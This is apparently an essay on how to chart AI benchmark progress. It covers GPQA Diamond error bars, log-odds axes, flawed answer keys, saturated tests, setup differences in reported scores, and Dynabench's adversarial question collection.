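Here s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A score of 93.0% on 198 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 89% to 97% and includes the 96.3% score.

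Overlapping error bars don't prove that the two systems are equally good. Both answered the same questions, so comparing their answers one by one can reveal a difference that separate error bars don't show. The caption also has to state what the bars represent. Epoch AI's bars extend one standard error on each side, which makes them about half as long as a 95% confidence interval.

Error bars don't cover differences in how people run the test. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. It attributes the gap to different settings. Later results agree much better. For Grok 4, Epoch AI lists 87.5% from the developer and 87% from its own runs.

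### More room near the top

On an ordinary accuracy axis, the best systems crowd together just below 100%. A logarithmic error axis spreads them out, and a logarithmic odds axis does the same at both ends of the scale:

odds = score / (1 − score)

On a log-odds axis, a rise from 90% to 99% covers the same distance as a rise from 1% to 10%, because each multiplies the odds by 11 (from 9 to 99 in the first case). This suits ARC-AGI-2, where the best score rose from 3.0% to 95.8%. In the formula behind Epoch AI's index, steady growth in capability also produces a straight line on this axis.

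But few readers think in odds, and the axis can't show a perfect score, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on ARC-AGI-3, because its odds are infinite. A logarithmic error axis can't show a perfect score either, because it has no zero.

Both axes also magnify the effect of mistakes in the answer key, so the chart should mark the test's likely ceiling. For GPQA Diamond, the website LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the 198 questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid.

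Shading the area from 92% to 100% would warn readers that scores there may partly reflect matches with the answer key on flawed questions. A firm line at 92% would be wrong, because systems have already scored above it. A system can match the key on a flawed question by luck, by having seen the answer, or because the intended answer is obvious. The drawback of shading is that many tests have no estimate of how many questions are flawed, and readers might assume that an unshaded panel has no flawed questions.

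### Which tests to include, and how to label each point

Charts should show when people stopped using a test. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another page of independent results, no longer adds models because the test is saturated. In its final ranking, from September 1, 2026, a model from February is first with 95.45%. On a chart of those results, the line for the best score would stay flat for half a year and then end. A label such as "testing ended" would keep readers from concluding that AI had stopped improving.

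Charts should also include tests that systems still fail. When Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September, it added GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents. GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 33.2%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported a best score of 12% in November on another new test, which covers work in fields such as chip design, finance and law.

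Low scores can also mislead when a test gives no partial credit. GDP.pdf gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion, and it has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents. If each document has one task, that is about 13 criteria per task. A system that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about a third of the tasks. A chart maker who adds such tests should choose them before looking at the results and explain how they are scored.

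The test setup can determine which side of the human line a point is on. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond in a setup where an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, received any question Fable 5 refused. Counting the refusals as failures reduces the score to 55.56%, which moves it from above both groups of experts to below both.

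A chart can use filled markers for independent tests and hollow ones for developers' own results, with a date and a short note on the setup beside each. Labeling every point on twelve lines would make a chart unreadable, so a crowded one may have to label only the first point, the crossing and the latest result. A note on the setup can be short enough to fit in a headline. One from EconoTimes (2026) gives both of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results and adds that they come from separate setups.

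### GPQA Diamond drawn three ways

The table shows each of three AI results on three scales. The first result is OpenAI's figure for o3. The second is the best score of 2025 in Stanford HAI's report. It is probably from GPT-5.2 Pro, which *GPQA Diamond* by There's AI For That lists at 93.2% on December 11. The third is GPT-6 Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis page in October 2026.

| Scale | o3, late 2024 | Best of 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Experts |
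|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the 81.2% baseline | 108% | 115% | 119% | 100% |
| Raw accuracy | 87.7% | 93.0% | 96.3% | 69.7–81.2% |
| Error rate | 12.3% | 7.0% | 3.7% | 18.8–30.3% |

On the ratio scale, a reader would conclude that AI passed the experts in 2024 and is now almost a fifth better. The reader couldn't tell that a perfect score would be only 123%, or that another group of experts scored much lower.

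A reader who sees raw accuracy plotted with a band would conclude that all three systems beat both groups of experts and that the test leaves little room for improvement. Progress would also seem to be slowing, because the first gain was 5.3 points and the second was 3.3.

The error rates give the opposite impression of the pace. Mistakes fell by 43% between the first two results and by 47% between the last two. A reader would conclude that progress has been steady and that experts make five to eight times as many mistakes as the newest system.

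All three versions support the conclusion that recent systems outscore these experts. The error rate is the best guide to how much systems have improved, as long as they miss more questions than are faulty. GPT-6 Astra misses about seven questions, and about 16 may be invalid, so its last gains could come partly from matching a flawed answer key. Raw accuracy with a band and a shaded ceiling is the safest of the three for a general reader.

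The three results also come from different testers. o3 scored 84.09% in Vals AI's run, which would lower the first point from 108% of the baseline to 104%. The tester hardly matters for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's best reported result at any effort setting is 96.0%.

### The case for the simple chart

A reader can understand the original chart in seconds, and every correction makes that harder. With all the corrections, the GPQA panel alone would contain a band, three error bars, a shaded ceiling, a note on when testing ended, and labels for the dates and setups. Few people would study a page of twelve such panels. Contextual AI observed that scientists and publications had used the figure as a "quick way" to show progress, and a chart that takes ten minutes to read would not be useful for that purpose.

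The simple chart's original message, that tests wear out quickly, has also held up. GPQA came out in November 2023 as a very hard test, and less than three years later two independent testers had stopped relying on it.

This is a good defence of the shared scale, but not of everything else on the popular versions of the chart. Some corrections make the chart almost no harder to read. A chart maker can use the tests' real names, label the human line to show whose scores set it, give the date of the last result and link to a table of raw scores. The full set of corrections makes more sense in a policy report that bases an argument on a single test.

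### Dynabench and tests that keep changing

Kiela's team wanted to change the tests, not the chart. Their platform, Dynabench, collects new questions that the best current systems get wrong. One round works like this:

1. The organizers choose one or more leading models as the target.
2. A person writes an example that the model should get wrong and other people should get right. Meta AI gives a restaurant review that calls the tacos "to die for" and complains that it "stinks" not to be able to return soon. The review is positive, but a model may label it negative.
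3. The model answers immediately. The writer sees how confident it was and can explain why it failed.
4. Other people check the examples that fooled the model.
5. The organizers release the examples for testing and training. When newer models can handle most of them, another round begins with those models as the target.

Kiela and colleagues reported these first results. The last column gives the confirmed model errors as a share of all the examples collected.

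| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

The team took these rates as clear evidence that language tasks were far from solved. As with ANLI, however, the rates don't show how well models did on ordinary text. They also depend on the writers' skill, and the hate-speech project used trained analysts instead of crowdworkers. That project has the best evidence that the rounds helped, because its examples became harder while the retrained models made fewer errors. The final model also scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests.

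The method is expensive. Writing and checking one ANLI example cost about $1.00, compared with $0.64 for MNLI, and the team expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool. Changing the questions also makes scores from different years hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues recommended testing new models on all earlier rounds as well as the latest.

The benefits for training may also run out quickly. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes the process mathematically, assuming that model builders can always get the error rate on the current data down to ε. Each new model trains partly on its predecessors' mistakes, so two models rarely fail on the same case. A majority vote of three models then has an error rate of roughly ε², or about 0.25% if ε is 5%.

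More rounds don't guarantee further improvement, because later models can get questions wrong that earlier ones got right. The process also collects more and more mislabeled questions, because a model that answers one correctly appears to have failed. Dynabench's human checks should reduce this problem, but they can't remove it when people disagree about the answer.

Meta transferred Dynabench to MLCommons, an engineering consortium, in 2022. By the time MLCommons announced its plans for the platform, Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. It then expanded beyond fooling models to hosting competitions. One competition, DataPerf, evaluates datasets and methods for improving them. In 2023, Contextual AI wrote that the platform was "still going strong" and that its datasets remained far from solved.

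Meta AI claimed at the launch that the process "cannot saturate". Each published round is a fixed test, so the claim can hold only while people keep paying for new rounds. GPT-3 barely beat guessing on ANLI in 2020, but the best recent scores may already be close to that test's ceiling.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that regularly updated tests resist saturation better, but they base this on a qualitative comparison. They also named ARC-AGI as a test that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but its first version no longer separates the best systems. New versions have helped only for a while. The third version lasted about six months in the adapted setup, though scores in the standard setup still have room to rise.
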